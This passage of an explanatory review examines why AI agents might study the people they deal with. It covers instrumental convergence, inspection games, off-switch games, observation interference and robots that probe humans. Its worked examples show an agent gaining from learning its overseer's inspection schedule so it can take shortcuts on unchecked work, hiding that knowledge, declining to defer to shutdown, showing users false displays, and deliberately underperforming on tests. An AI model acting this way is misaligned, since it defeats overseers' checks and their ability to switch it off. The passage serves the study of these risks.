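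### Knowledge of people as a means to almost any end

The permit agent's goal obviously depends on an official. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would find many of the same means useful. If knowledge is one of those means, even an agent that proves theorems might find facts about people useful, since people supply its computers and can switch it off.

Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all AI systems will have drives towards self-knowledge and self-improvement. A system that improves its own software benefits over its entire future, so it has a strong reason to find improvements, and to study itself if it lacks a good model of how it works. This argument depends on the benefits lasting. A fact about a particular official does not stay useful for that long, as the table shows, but skill at finding out what officials want can last much longer. Omohundro's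 reasoning therefore gives a system a stronger reason to get better at learning about people than to collect facts about them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, extends the argument to information. He expects many kinds of agents to value better reasoning and knowledge as means to their goals, because both tend to improve decisions. But he notes that which knowledge is useful depends on the agent's goal and situation, and much of it is irrelevant. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may also have little need for knowledge of its own. For instance, an agent that can ask a trustworthy colleague how to approach the official has less reason to investigate the official. Knowledge also takes time and effort to acquire, and an agent may be better off without it when the agent needs to make a credible commitment or when other people care about what it knows.

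In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people reach their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. Likewise, the value of 25 for knowing the official's type leaves out the effort and risk of finding it out, and what else the agent could do with the time.

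Gallow then asks what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He proves that, for any two acts in a one-off decision, such an agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. When there are more options or a series of decisions, some biases appear. The agent tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its desires and acts that allow it more choices later. Gallow finds no such bias towards cognitive enhancement, and suggests there might even be one against it, because an agent cannot foresee what it will choose once it is smarter.

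This is a good objection to predicting that an agent with unknown desires will study people, but it is weaker when the goal is known. Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI system's desires are random, but he thinks it fair to suppose that training a system for a task makes it more likely to desire to do that task. Knowing the official's type is valuable to the agent because its goal is to get permits, and developers deliberately give agents goals like that.

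His bias towards later choices also seems to favour looking when it is free, though he does not discuss the case. With three pitches and two types, an agent that looks first can choose among nine plans, each assigning a pitch to each type, while one that doesn't look has only three because it must use the same pitch for both types. Even with random desires, the best of the nine is more likely than not to beat the best of the three.

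Gallow does give an example of an agent that gives up something it values to avoid learning about people. The agent wants only paperclips. The people who built the test have studied its program and predicted whether, at the end, it will hand over one paperclip. If they predicted that it would, they have already given it 100. The agent can first give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. If it hears the prediction, it will see no point in handing over the paperclip. The testers, who are never wrong, will have foreseen this, so it ends with nothing. If it avoids hearing the prediction, it will hand over the paperclip, because doing so is a sign that it has the 100, and it ends with 9. An agent able to bind itself to a plan would refuse to give up the 90, hand over the one paperclip anyway and keep 99. Good's theorem fails here because what the agent learns changes what it later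 does, and the testers' reward depends on their prediction of what it will do.

Other philosophers have asked what the convergence argument depends on. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, makes the same distinction between what would help an agent and what it will pursue. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the argument requires an account of what it means to promote a goal. The value of information provides such an account for an agent with a stated payoff, but there is no equally obvious measure for a system whose goals are vague or inconsistent.

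The goal also has to last as long as the knowledge is meant to be useful. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a patient agent may have less to gain from studying people than its patience suggests. A 10% chance each round that the agent will drop its goal has the same effect on the permit calculation as a discount factor of 0.9, and reduces 2,500 to roughly 250. Vojta, in a LessWrong post, similarly limits convergence reasoning to agents with stable, well-defined goals and a disposition to maximise. He thinks many AI systems are not like that, or at least do not start out that way.

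In a reply to critics that discusses Gallow's result, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think the exact strength of convergence arguments is still under investigation. They are sympathetic to the point that AI systems might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, much as a state can seek power without obliterating its rivals. Similarly, an agent may have some reason to study people but not enough to justify an intrusive or resource-intensive search.

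### Whether a general agent must have a model of people

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals has learned a predictive model of its environment, even if its designers never built one into it.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain situation leads to a certain outcome. Let n be the largest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle, and let δ be its maximum failure rate, so that it achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can then produce an estimate P̂ with

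|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an official grants 90% of one kind of application and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 14 percentage points for 11-step goals and about 4.5 points for 101-step goals. The agent's choices must therefore reflect more accurate knowledge as its goals get longer.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. In the permit example, the agent's first move must commit it to one of two outcomes over the next 100 applications: the official grants at most r of them, or the official grants more than r. A competent agent picks the likelier outcome. The observer raises r step by step and notes where the agent switches. If it switches near 90, the observer can infer from its choices that the official grants about 90% of such applications.

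Richens and colleagues also show that none of this applies to an agent that pursues only immediate results. Such an agent can choose perfectly, yet an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from its choices. For example, it needs to know which pitch works best, but not how often that pitch works.

Tests of the method used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

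In principle the theorem covers people as well as machines. If the official is part of the environment, and the agent can achieve many different multi-step goals that depend on the official's rulings, then it must have learned how the official tends to respond. But the proof uses simple navigation tasks for a single agent, and its assumptions fit people badly. The agent must be able to observe its environment completely, but officials do not display their beliefs. Every state must be reachable from every other, but an official who has lost trust in an applicant may never regain it. Probabilities must also stay the same over time. *MetaMind* (2026) notes that when several decision-makers act on and react to one another, reliable prediction requires inferring their hidden goals and beliefs and how these change.

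*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random, provided that the failure rate is below one half. The goals must refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without realising it. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it may not need to know the underlying world at all. "Win the official's sincere support" is a goal about a hidden state, but most commercial goals are closer to "receive the permit", which is a goal about an observation. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, as most people seeking a permit would want.

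The breadth of an agent's goals matters as much as their length. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) emphasises that a world model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. An agent that only files permits could manage with a crude model of officials, whereas one that also negotiates, recruits and campaigns would need to predict people in many more situations. It would need to know still more if it had to cope with changes in people or institutions. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The 2025 paper shows that adapting to such changes requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals in a fixed environment.

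These theorems concern what a capable agent has already learned, which for a language model might come mostly from text written by people. None of them implies that the agent will look for facts about people. Richens and colleagues also note that they prove a model exists in the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

The 2025 theorem also concerns general regularities, such as how an official who cares about noise responds to each pitch, and leaves open how the agent finds out which type of official it is facing. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) comes closer to that problem by considering an agent that isn't told which environment it is in and must work it out from its own history. Whatever such an agent needs to know about its environment has to be in its memory. An agent that moves among many officials would therefore have to remember how each of them has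 behaved, at least where the differences affect what it should do next.

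## When the overseer responds: results from game theory

In the examples so far, the people an agent studies do not react to being studied. The official's type stays the same whether or not the agent looks it up. Overseers often do react, for instance by checking more of the agent's work or giving it less to do. Game theory covers these cases because it is the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other decision-makers do.

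### An inspection game

Suppose an overseer inspects 30% of the pieces of work an agent submits. The agent's payoff is 60 for a piece done properly, whether or not the overseer inspects it. For a shortcut, the payoff is 100 if the overseer does not inspect the piece and −100 if the overseer does.

If the agent knows only the inspection rate, it expects 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 from a shortcut, so it complies and gets 60. If it knows which pieces the overseer will inspect, it complies on those and takes the shortcut on the rest, for an average of 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 100 = 88. The list of inspections is therefore worth 88 − 60 = 28 per piece.

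| What the agent knows | Best plan | Payoff per piece | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30% rate | Always comply | 60 | – |
| A forecast of each inspection, right 60% of the time | Always comply | 60 | 0 |
| A forecast of each inspection, right 80% of the time | Take the shortcut if the forecast is "no inspection" | 72.8 | 12.8 |
| The full list | Take the shortcut on every uninspected piece | 88 | 28 |

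As with the permit, information too weak to change what the agent does is worthless to it. Here, a forecast has to be right about 63% of the time before the agent would act on it.

A heavier penalty does not deter an agent that has the list, because that agent is never caught. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would give an uninformed agent even more reason to comply, but the informed agent would still get 88.

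The list is worth nothing to an agent whose goal gives the shortcut no advantage. For example, an agent that cares about the quality of the work might value even an uninspected shortcut at only 20, and would then comply whatever the list contained.

The overseer can also make the list worthless by drawing the inspections at random after the agent submits its work. The agent can then learn only the inspection rate, but this can still be worth knowing because the agent prefers the shortcut whenever the rate is below 20%. If the agent thinks the rate is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, it expects 30% and complies, for a payoff of 60. If it knew the rate, it would take shortcuts at 10% for a payoff of 80 and comply at 50% for 60. The average is 70, which is 10 more than the payoff from always complying, so knowing the rate is worth 10.

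### When it hurts to be known to know

So far the overseer has kept to the same inspection rate whatever the agent knows. Now suppose the overseer gains 50 from each piece done properly, loses 100 from each uninspected shortcut and spends 60 on each inspection. With an uninformed agent, the overseer nets an average of 50 − 0.3 × 60 = 32 per piece.

An overseer that finds out the agent has the list expects to lose 73 per piece. Inspecting everything would stop the shortcuts, but the overseer would still lose 10 per piece, so it does best to stop giving the agent work. The agent's payoff then falls from 60 to 0. The list is worth 28 to the agent if the overseer never learns about it, and −60 if the overseer knows from the start.

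Suspicion alone can have the same effect. At the 30% inspection rate, the overseer stops handing out work once it thinks there is more than about a 30% chance that the agent has the list. An agent that has never seen the list then loses 60 as well, and would benefit from being able to prove it has no access.

Good's theorem still holds if the agent gathers information in secret, but not if the overseer finds out and reacts. In the model, an agent whose goals conflict with its overseer's therefore benefits from hiding what it knows about the overseer.

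Negative values of this kind are common in games. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of games with a first-mover advantage, in which the second player does worse by seeing the first player's move. The paper proves that in almost any game, a small amount of extra information can have negative value unless there are limits set in advance on how the game may change.

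The amount of information can also matter. In *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020), one player can buy a chance of seeing the other's choice. In one of its games, a small chance helps the buyer, but above a certain threshold the other player switches to a safer strategy to avoid exploitation, which leaves the buyer worse off. The buyer would then prefer to commit to ignoring the information, but can't ignore it after seeing it.

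People may also stop sharing information with someone who already knows too much. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) considers a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. If the receiver investigates beforehand, it may become so sure of some facts that the sender no longer has a reason to send an informative message. The receiver can lose more from this than it gained from the investigation. Similarly, an official who would speak frankly to an applicant who knows little might say nothing useful to one who has studied the official's record.

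### Goals the agent shares with a person

An agent can have reason to study its overseer even when the two are not in conflict. In an assistance game, the agent shares a person's objective but has to learn what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced this model to describe how a robot could pursue what a person wants without a complete statement of it.

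In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Only the person knows how much she values each item. The two values add up to 1.

If all the person's possible preferences are equally likely, an uninformed robot should make 50 of each, for an expected payoff of 50. If it knew her preferences exactly, it could expect 67.8, so the information is worth 17.8. She gets this benefit too, because the payoff is hers.

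If she makes two items of the kind she prefers, the robot learns her preference and its expected payoff is 67.5. She can do slightly better by making one of each when she is almost indifferent between them. This gives up a little value in her own two items, but the robot learns that it should make 50 of each, which raises its expected payoff to the full 67.8. Because they share an objective, she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though neither is rewarded separately for doing so.

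Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the pair can act optimally by considering only the current situation and the robot's belief about what the person wants. Facts about the person that do not bear on her wants are useless to such a robot. However, this assumes that the two can agree on a perfect plan in advance. If the person makes mistakes, even a robot that shares her goals has reason to learn about them.

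### Why an agent might let a person switch it off

An agent that is switched off usually cannot achieve its goal, so it may have a reason to disable its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty about what a person wants can give the agent a reason to leave the switch enabled.

The robot in their game can take an action, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. If it defers, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth U to the person, and being switched off is worth 0. The robot wants to maximise the person's payoff but does not know U. If the person always stops a harmful action and allows a helpful one, the gain from deferring is

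Δ = E[ max(U, 0) ] − max( E[U], 0 )

This is Howard's formula for the value of information, applied to whether U is above or below zero. The value is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. It thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected payoff of 10. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so the expected payoff is 18. Deferring to her is therefore worth 8 more than booking at once.

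The gain from deferring shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident that the booking is good for her. If it thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, deferring brings an expected 40.5 instead of 40. If it is certain, deferring adds nothing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their model is limited because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. If the robot has another source, it may have a reason to disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself. In the hotel example, an assistant that could tell from Alice's records whether she would like the hotel would expect 18 without asking her. The value of learning what a person wants is a reason to defer only if deferring is the best way to learn it. Surveillance can weaken that reason, even in an agent that means well, by giving the agent another way to learn.

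A designer could try to preserve the incentive by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The person must also be reasonably good at deciding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their work to any pattern of human error and any belief the robot might have, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

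### Neth's objections

Neth has two objections to the idea that uncertainty guarantees deference. The first is that an agent may not value learning. Good's theorem does not cover an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case. Such an agent may avoid evidence because it could be misleading, and designers might want this caution. The second is that an agent may update incorrectly, because correct updating is computationally intractable in general and real agents can at best approximate it. According to Neth, an agent with any chance of updating incorrectly should turn down free information in some situations.

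The other objection is that the agent may value learning but not be certain to learn what the person actually wants. Alice might lie or deceive herself, or the assistant might mishear her. Suppose that her answer is the opposite of what she wants with probability ε. Neth calculates that the more confident assistant should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. The same calculation gives a much higher limit for the less confident one:

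| What the booking may be worth to Alice | Book at once | Defer, if her answers are never wrong | Error rate above which booking at once is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

Neth explains that deferring differs from learning because an agent that defers gives up the option of going ahead after a "no". An agent can therefore be willing to hear its overseer's answer but unwilling to defer to it. At an error rate of 2%, the more confident assistant expects about 39.7 from deferring. If it could hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself, it would expect 40, because it would book the hotel whatever she said.

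One reply is that the assistant is right not to defer if its confidence is justified, and Neth accepts that this may be so when the assistant starts from reasonable beliefs. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying a person's preferences correctly, and specifying the right starting beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. This second objection seems more serious than the first because it applies even to an ideally rational agent.

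It also gives a cooperative agent a reason to study how reliable its overseer is. If Alice's error rate is equally likely to be 0% or 4%, the more confident assistant books at once and expects 40. If it could find out which, it would defer to Alice if she never errs and book at once otherwise, for an average of 40.25. The information is worth only 0.25, but it can make the assistant more willing to defer.

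### When the person and the agent see different things

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has file-deletion code that is equally likely to suit an old or a new operating system. The assistant can see which system the code suits, but only the user knows which one the computer has.

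| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, for an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the user can infer from being asked that the code is new, and the average rises to 1.75. An assistant that fully shares the user's goals therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational.

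Garber and colleagues show that giving either side more information never lowers the payoff the pair can achieve if both act optimally, but it can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the system, when the user knows only whether the version is 1 or 2, the assistant always asks the user. If the user knows the exact version, the assistant asks about only one of the two kinds of code. The payoff rises from 1 to about 1.33, but the user gets fewer chances to stop the assistant.

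### Interfering with what a person sees

An assistant can also change what the person observes. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, say that an assistant interferes if it gives the person less information than another action with otherwise identical effects would have. They show that even an optimal assistant with no goals of its own may interfere.

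An assistant may interfere to pass on what it knows. In one example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of a program. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the user's other software but has no other way to tell the user, so it makes the list more useful by hiding the incompatible ones.

An assistant may also interfere with what a person sees to learn her preferences. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a great deal whether a computer is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little which company made the chip. The assistant knows neither preference and will later have to choose a computer for her. Both of today's computers are built for ordinary processors, so if the assistant displays them accurately, her choice will reveal only which company she prefers. If it makes one look like a graphics machine, her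 choice will reveal which type of processor she prefers, which matters more to her.

An illustrative example shows how this probe can benefit the user. If getting her preferred chip company is worth 1 to her, the false display loses her 0.5 on average today, because she no longer chooses by company. If the right kind of machine is worth 10 to her on each later job and the wrong kind is worth nothing, the assistant would get her 5 on average by guessing and 10 by knowing which kind is right. The false display therefore gains her 5 on every later job.

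The motive disappears if the user can tell the assistant what she prefers. Emmons and colleagues prove that with unlimited communication in both directions, there is always an optimal solution in which the assistant does not interfere and the user takes what she sees at face value. The motive would also disappear if the user played optimally, for example by picking the left-hand machine as a code for "I prefer graphics machines". But the two would have to agree on this code in advance, and she would sometimes have to pick a machine she likes less, so Emmons and colleagues consider such play implausible.

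They acknowledge that real communication takes time and effort and that people and AI systems sometimes misunderstand each other. If questions are burdensome enough, an assistant might still prefer the false display, especially if the user's effort is the only downside it considers.

Human error also gives an AI a motive to withhold information. In one example, a user must choose between two settings. One is worth nothing, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact value, while a summary only identifies the better setting, which is worth 4 on average. In the model, people make more mistakes when the options seem close in value. With the error rate that Emmons and colleagues use, the user gets about 3.93 on average from the summary and 3.86 from the manual. Communication does not remove this motive, because neither side is hiding anything that the other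 needs to know.

They also simulated a game in which a person picks one of five products and an assistant can hide some of them. When the assistant had no information that the person lacked, each additional product it hid lowered the payoff. The more such information it had, the more products it was worth hiding. If the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which in effect made the choice for the person.

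Emmons and colleagues prefer the word "interference" to "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. Users of real assistants rarely know the policy that well, so for them a false display may be hard to distinguish from deception.

### Rules that work even if the agent knows them

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested participants behave as the designer wants. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply it to an AI agent whose preferences and abilities the designer does not know. The agent first makes a report, which could be its performance in a test. It can hide an ability but cannot fake one it lacks. The rules then determine its rewards and the actions it may take.

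The designer needs the agent to report honestly and then follow instructions, so the rules must also deter it from misreporting and then disobeying, for example by pretending to be less capable and then doing something dangerous. Since the agent knows the rules when it chooses, rules that meet these conditions do not need to be secret. In the inspection game, a random 30% check after submission does not need to be secret either, because an agent that knows the rate still prefers to comply.

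Bergemann and colleagues mostly study what the designer's information about the agent is worth. In a model of sandbagging, where an agent deliberately underperforms in tests, the designer can do as well as if it knew the agent's ability and bias perfectly, provided that more capable agents are less biased. Learning the agent's ability and bias some other way would then be worth nothing. If more capable agents are more biased, asking the agent to reveal its ability and bias is futile, and the best the designer can do is allow every agent the same set of actions. Independent evidence about the agent could then be valuable.

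*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends this approach to ongoing relationships, where what an overseer observes today can change what the agent may do tomorrow. Tian separates the evidence that monitoring can produce from how the designer uses and discloses it. Better monitoring never reduces the designer's options, because the designer can ignore the extra evidence. But disclosing everything may not be optimal, because disclosure can change how the agent behaves.

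In the inspection game, suppose staffing allows a 10% inspection rate in half of all months and a 50% rate in the others. If the overseer announces each month's rate, the agent takes shortcuts in every 10% month. If the overseer keeps the rate secret, the agent expects 30% and always complies. The announcement is worth 10 per piece to the agent, and the overseer loses compliance in half of the months.

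### The same fact under different objectives

In these models, the agent's goal determines how it uses what it knows about its overseer. If a cooperative assistant knows Alice's error rate, it can better decide when to defer to her, while an agent with other goals could use it to get a bad proposal approved.

The list of inspections can also serve either purpose if the agent can do more than comply or take a shortcut. Suppose an agent wants the work to be free of errors, and each piece has a 10% chance of containing one. The agent loses 100 points for each error that nobody catches and 4 points for each piece it checks. The overseer inspects 30% of the pieces, and both catch every error in the pieces they examine. Without the list, the agent checks every piece and loses 4 points on each, because leaving them all unchecked would lose it an average of 7 points per piece. With the list, it checks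 only the 70% that the overseer will not inspect, which lowers its average loss to 2.8 points per piece.

The list is worth 1.2 per piece to this agent and 28 to the one that wants to take shortcuts. Both would ask for it, so the overseer could not tell from the request alone which agent it was dealing with. Once they had the list, the agent that wants error-free work would take extra care over the uninspected pieces, while the other would take shortcuts on them. With these numbers, an overseer that cannot tell the two apart loses little by withholding the list.

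## Experiments with robots, games and persuasion: how much knowing people adds

Decision theory and game theory show when information about people can be valuable, but the payoffs in the examples so far are invented. Experiments can measure the gain. Researchers compare an agent that has some information about a person with one that lacks it, and record how quickly the agent and the person finish a job together, how many points the agent scores, or how far the person's opinion moves.

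Almost all of these experiments either give the agent information about people or reward it for gathering that information. They therefore measure how much the information is worth to the agent, but reveal little about whether an agent would look for it on its own.

### Robots that probe people

A driver who wants to change lanes may edge toward the next lane to see whether the car there makes room. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) gave a simulated self-driving car an objective that makes it do the same.

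The car does not know whether the driver near it is attentive or distracted. It has a probability for each possibility, called its belief b, which it updates after every reaction. Its uncertainty is the entropy of this belief, H(b), which is 1 bit when both possibilities are equally likely and 0 when the car is certain. Its reward at each step is

H(b before) − H(b after) + λ · (task reward)

The information gain is the difference between the two entropies. A car that goes from 50% to 90% confidence that the driver is attentive gains about 0.53 bits. The task reward, weighted by λ, covers ordinary driving, including avoiding collisions.

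To plan a probe, the car predicts how each type of driver would react to it. An action is informative if the two types would react very differently. The predictions come from a model of driving fitted to demonstrations in a simulator. For distracted drivers, Sadigh and colleagues reduced the model's weight on avoiding other cars. On a highway, the car nudged into the driver's lane or braked in front of the driver, and at an intersection it inched forward.

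Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove against the car in a simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. In both cases, the probing car assigned a higher probability to the driver's true state than a car that only observed. For safety, it also limited its probes when drivers were distracted, by moving back into its own lane, braking less sharply or backing away from the intersection.

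The comparison car, whose reward covered only collision avoidance, did not probe. It stayed in its lane or waited at the intersection. However, it chose each action using its current belief and updated that belief only afterwards, so it could not plan actions in order to learn. A car with the same reward that could plan this way might still have a reason to probe.

Suppose going first at the intersection is worth 10 if the other driver is attentive and −100 if the driver is distracted, waiting is worth 0, and the two types are equally likely. A car that plans only with its current belief waits and gets 0. A car that first inches forward, and then goes only if the other driver slows down, has an expected reward of 5. A car that planned one step further ahead would therefore inch forward for the task reward alone, as long as doing so reduced that reward by less than 5.

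Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, explains that the information term substitutes for this kind of looking ahead. A full solution, which treats the driver's type as a hidden part of the situation, would automatically balance learning against driving, but nobody could compute one for continuous motion. Sadigh and colleagues mention one exception, in which Nikolaidis and co-authors proposed solving the full problem for discrete states. In theory, probing follows from the task reward, but the 2016 experiment doesn't show whether a practical system would discover it without help.

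Like a curiosity reward, the information term also rewards the car for learning things that make no difference to its driving. Sadigh and colleagues measured how accurate the car's beliefs were but not how well it drove, and they do not claim that their method solves the driving problem better. They add that people may not like being probed, and that a defensive driver might become more aggressive in response.

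*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends probing to crowds. The robot moves among tens of people, choosing its path to provoke reactions, and estimates three personality traits from how they walk: psychoticism, extraversion and neuroticism. On average in simulation, probing reduced the error of these estimates by 29.2% and the robot's uncertainty by 79.9% compared with passive observation.

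The robot's main goal is to estimate personality, so these figures show how much more a robot can learn by probing, but not what that knowledge would be worth to a robot with a different main goal. Ji and colleagues also had to tune the robot to behave less aggressively to keep people comfortable, because the goal of estimating personality would not have made it considerate on its own.

### Robots that learn while doing something useful

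Other robot experiments measured task performance. Dragan describes an online study in which 234 people worked with a simulated robot to visit targets as quickly as possible. One version of the robot kept to its original plan, another replanned each time the person reached a target, and a third predicted the person's next target and adjusted in advance. Replanning was significantly faster than keeping to the original plan. Predicting the next target worked better still, so the robot gained from modelling the person without probing them.

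Dragan also describes a driving study in which a car earned significantly more reward by predicting how drivers would react than by treating them as moving obstacles. Its model of drivers came from earlier driving data, so the gain was due to knowledge of how drivers behave in general, not of the particular driver.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that probe for a person's goal while working on a task. In its cooking task, a person and a robot take turns to prepare one of 30 meals, and only the person knows which. Many recipes begin the same way, so the robot steers toward what the paper calls critical decision points, situations where people with different goals would do different things next. For example, if the meal could be a salad or a stew, the robot fetches the remaining ingredients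 that both need. The person then puts kale in either the bowl or the pan, which reveals the dish.

The robot adds up how much the likely next actions differ between each pair of possible goals, and treats a situation as a critical decision point if the total exceeds a threshold. It plans several moves ahead and scores each plan by how many recipes its actions would be useful for and how much the plan would clarify the person's goal. Ghose and colleagues compared the robot with three alternatives by counting the steps each needed beyond a perfect run, which takes 18.7 steps on average.

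| Method | Average extra steps in simulation | Extra steps with a real robot, making a smoothie | Extra steps with a real robot, making a parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history of the task | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information-gain maximisation, adapted from Sadigh | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Inferring the goal without steering the person | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

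Ghose and colleagues argue that information-gain maximisation is short-sighted because it picks the action that reduces uncertainty fastest, even when this raises the robot's confidence in the wrong goal and more general actions would help the person more. In the smoothie trial, this method led the robot to fetch an onion.

But their version of the method rewarded actions that fitted the most likely recipe as well as actions that gained information. And if a robot's probabilities are correct, new evidence raises the probability of the true goal on average. The wrong turns may therefore come more from errors in the learned goal predictor, which identified the right recipe about 84% of the time in validation. The comparison still shows that how a robot gathers information can matter as much as the amount it gathers. However, the simulated person followed scripted recipes, and one of the researchers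 played the person in the two real-robot trials.

More surprisingly, when the method's parts were tested separately, a robot that only took generally useful actions, with no term for information, still predicted the person's goal well. It did the shared work itself, so most of the actions left to the person revealed their goal. However, it wasted steps by delaying more specific actions. An agent may therefore learn a lot about people as a by-product of work it would have done anyway, even if nothing in its objective rewards learning.

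Ghose and colleagues also made the person an opponent in a game of hide-and-seek. The hider followed a secret route, dodged when it saw the robot and then returned to the route. The robot let itself be seen so that the hider would dodge toward a critical decision point, then moved out of sight to watch where the hider went next. In a real room, it caught the hider in 27 time steps on average, compared with 51 for a robot that gave chase whenever the hider was visible and 66 for one that searched at random.

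Here the information clearly helped with the task. But the method relied on the hider keeping the same strategy, and the researcher who controlled the hider followed a set route. A person who understood the method could have changed plans, as an overseer can change an inspection schedule.

### Opponents and partners in games

A robot that has to tell recipes apart needs facts about one person. Games allow a broader comparison between agents with data on how people play and agents without it.

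In some games an agent can do without data about people. A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. In every such game with finitely many strategies, each player has an equilibrium strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result whatever the opponent does. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, a program that trained only on games against itself and beat the strongest existing programs.

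Knowing the opponent can still be valuable in such a game. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who follows the equilibrium strategy of picking each option a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone, including opponents who make mistakes. If the opponent picks rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, a player who knows this can always choose paper and win an average of 0.25 points per round.

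When players have to cooperate, an agent with no information about people has no such guarantee. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points by delivering soups. They trained some agents by having them play with copies of themselves (self-play), and others by having them play with a model that imitated recorded human play.

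The self-play agents did very well with each other, but with the human model they did significantly worse than agents trained to play with it. Two copies of the same agent can settle on a routine, such as always walking around the counter in one direction, that a human partner doesn't know. In a study with real people, the agents trained with the human model again did better, but by a smaller margin. Much of the benefit came from adapting to the partner's style of play. Carroll and colleagues also tested a planning algorithm, which benefited from a human model only if the model matched its partner exactly.

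Later work made human data less important in this game. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained a varied group of self-play agents, saved copies of them at different skill levels, and then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of them. With human partners, the new agent scored higher than one trained with a model of human play, and people preferred it. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, kept a single training partner but generated an enormous number of different kitchens. Their agents also outperformed competing methods when playing with real people.

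The value of human data therefore depends heavily on what the agent would do without it. A model of human play was worth a lot compared with ordinary self-play, but it did not make up for the lack of varied practice. Likewise, knowing an official's type is worth less to an agent with a better general pitch. But Overcooked is a simple game with few sensible ways to play, so varied practice can cover most of what a person might do. Practice is less likely to cover that much in a negotiation.

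### Diplomacy

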